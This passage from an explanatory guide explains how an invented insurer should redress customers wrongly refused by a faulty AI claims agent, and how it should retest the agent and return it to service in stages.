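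Some files won't show when the household could have noticed the leak, because the agent never asked. ASIC's *Making it right* (2022), a field guide for firms, says to avoid asking customers for information and to give them the benefit of the doubt if the firm's records are inadequate. The insurer will then make some payments it didn't owe. Demanding two-month-old evidence of a leak that the customer has since repaired would be worse, because the insurer's own mistake is the reason the evidence is missing.

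The field guide also suggests dividing affected customers into groups, so that a firm can start paying one group while it is still investigating another. Customers in financial difficulty can come first. For the invented insurer, these would include anyone who can't use their kitchen or who borrowed money for the repair. Affected customers should be included in the review automatically, without having to reply to a letter, according to a summary of the Australian rules on the legal news site Mondaq. An opt-in scheme would have the same problem as relying on complaints, because people who don't answer letters often don't appeal either.

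Claimants can also be hard to reach. Michigan sent some notices only to online accounts that claimants had stopped using when their benefits ended. In October 2016, it posted Mendyk a new decision, but the letter came back as undeliverable. An insurer can reach most of its customers more easily because they are still paying premiums, but it should try phone and email as well as post for the rest. The message should explain why the earlier decision was wrong, how much the insurer will now pay, and how to challenge the new amount.

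The complaints team also needs to know about the fault so that it can recognise calls about it, and an ombudsman or court handling a refusal affected by the fault needs the corrected facts before ruling. Whether the insurer must also report to a regulator, and how quickly, depends on the country and the scale of the failure. The compliance team should work that out before an incident, since the deadline may start when somebody in claims first suspects a fault.

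### What to test again before the agent returns

After repairing the search tool, the insurer still needs evidence that the agent decides water-damage claims correctly. READY, the method for testing agents described earlier, includes rules for deciding which old evidence is still valid after a change. Chatrath and colleagues record the exact versions of the agent, tools, claims and grading that produced each test result. How much testing the insurer has to repeat depends on which of these changed.

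| What changed | What to do | Example at the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption, such as the target, the cost of a review or reviewers' success rate | Recalculate from existing results | Reviewers turn out to catch 50% of errors, so combined reliability is 92.5% instead of 94.8% |
| The definition of a correct decision | Grade the stored traces again, if they contain everything the new definition needs | The insurer decides that every refusal letter must mention the ombudsman |
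| The agent, its tools or documents, or the kind of claims | Run the agent again and test it as if it were new | Engineers repair the search tool |

An expert can regrade past claims under a new definition only if the stored traces contain the information it requires. Suppose the insurer changes its definition so that a refusal for a slow leak is correct only if the agent asked when the damage became visible. The traces show whether it asked, so an expert can regrade them. But if the new definition depends on what the customer would have answered, the traces don't contain that information, and the agent has to handle new claims. Regrading also shouldn't overwrite existing records. Chatrath and colleagues want corrections to create new records, so if a July error rate of 4% turns out to be too low, it stays on file beside the corrected figure.

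Chatrath and colleagues propose these rules without testing them in a real incident, but the rules fit the water-damage fault well. The repair changes a tool, so the agent needs new runs. The claims will change too, because customers who learn that their policy covers hidden leaks will report damage they would once have paid for themselves.

Engineers can run the agent on the 525 re-decided claims during the repair to check that it now retrieves the right clause. These claims aren't a fair final test, since the engineers will have adjusted the agent until it got them right. The final test needs claims that nobody used in the repair, and the insurer can get them by shadow running the agent while people are deciding all water-damage claims.

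Suppose the insurer requires the top of the 95% interval for the agent's error rate to be below 10%. With 200 claims, which take a little over two weeks to arrive, the agent passes if it makes 11 errors or fewer. An agent that is back at its usual 4% error rate would pass about nine times in ten, and an agent with a true error rate of 10% would pass less than 2% of the time. If the insurer used only 100 claims, the limit would be four errors, and an agent with a 4% error rate would fail more than a third of the time.

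Passing that test shouldn't be enough to return the agent to service. The head of risk should also see that the explanation correctly predicted which claims were wrong, and that an automatic check now compares the wording in each trace with the customer's policy and holds the decision if they differ. Somebody should test this check with a mismatched claim. The insurer can still be correcting past claims at that point, but it should have a complete list of them and enough reviewers assigned to finish. Otherwise the work may stall once the agent is back and there is less pressure to complete it.

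The insurer can then restore the agent's authority in stages. From its first day back, the agent might pay water-damage claims without human approval, while a person confirms its refusals for another two months and experts audit 50 of these claims a month instead of 20.

If the agent fails the test, the engineers will probably find another problem, fix it and want to rerun the same 200 claims. READY doesn't allow this, because a system that somebody has adjusted after seeing the test results needs a test on new cases, so the insurer has to wait for another 200 claims. Until then, the reviewers will spend 175 hours a month handling water damage claims, and the head of claims should plan for at least two months of this.
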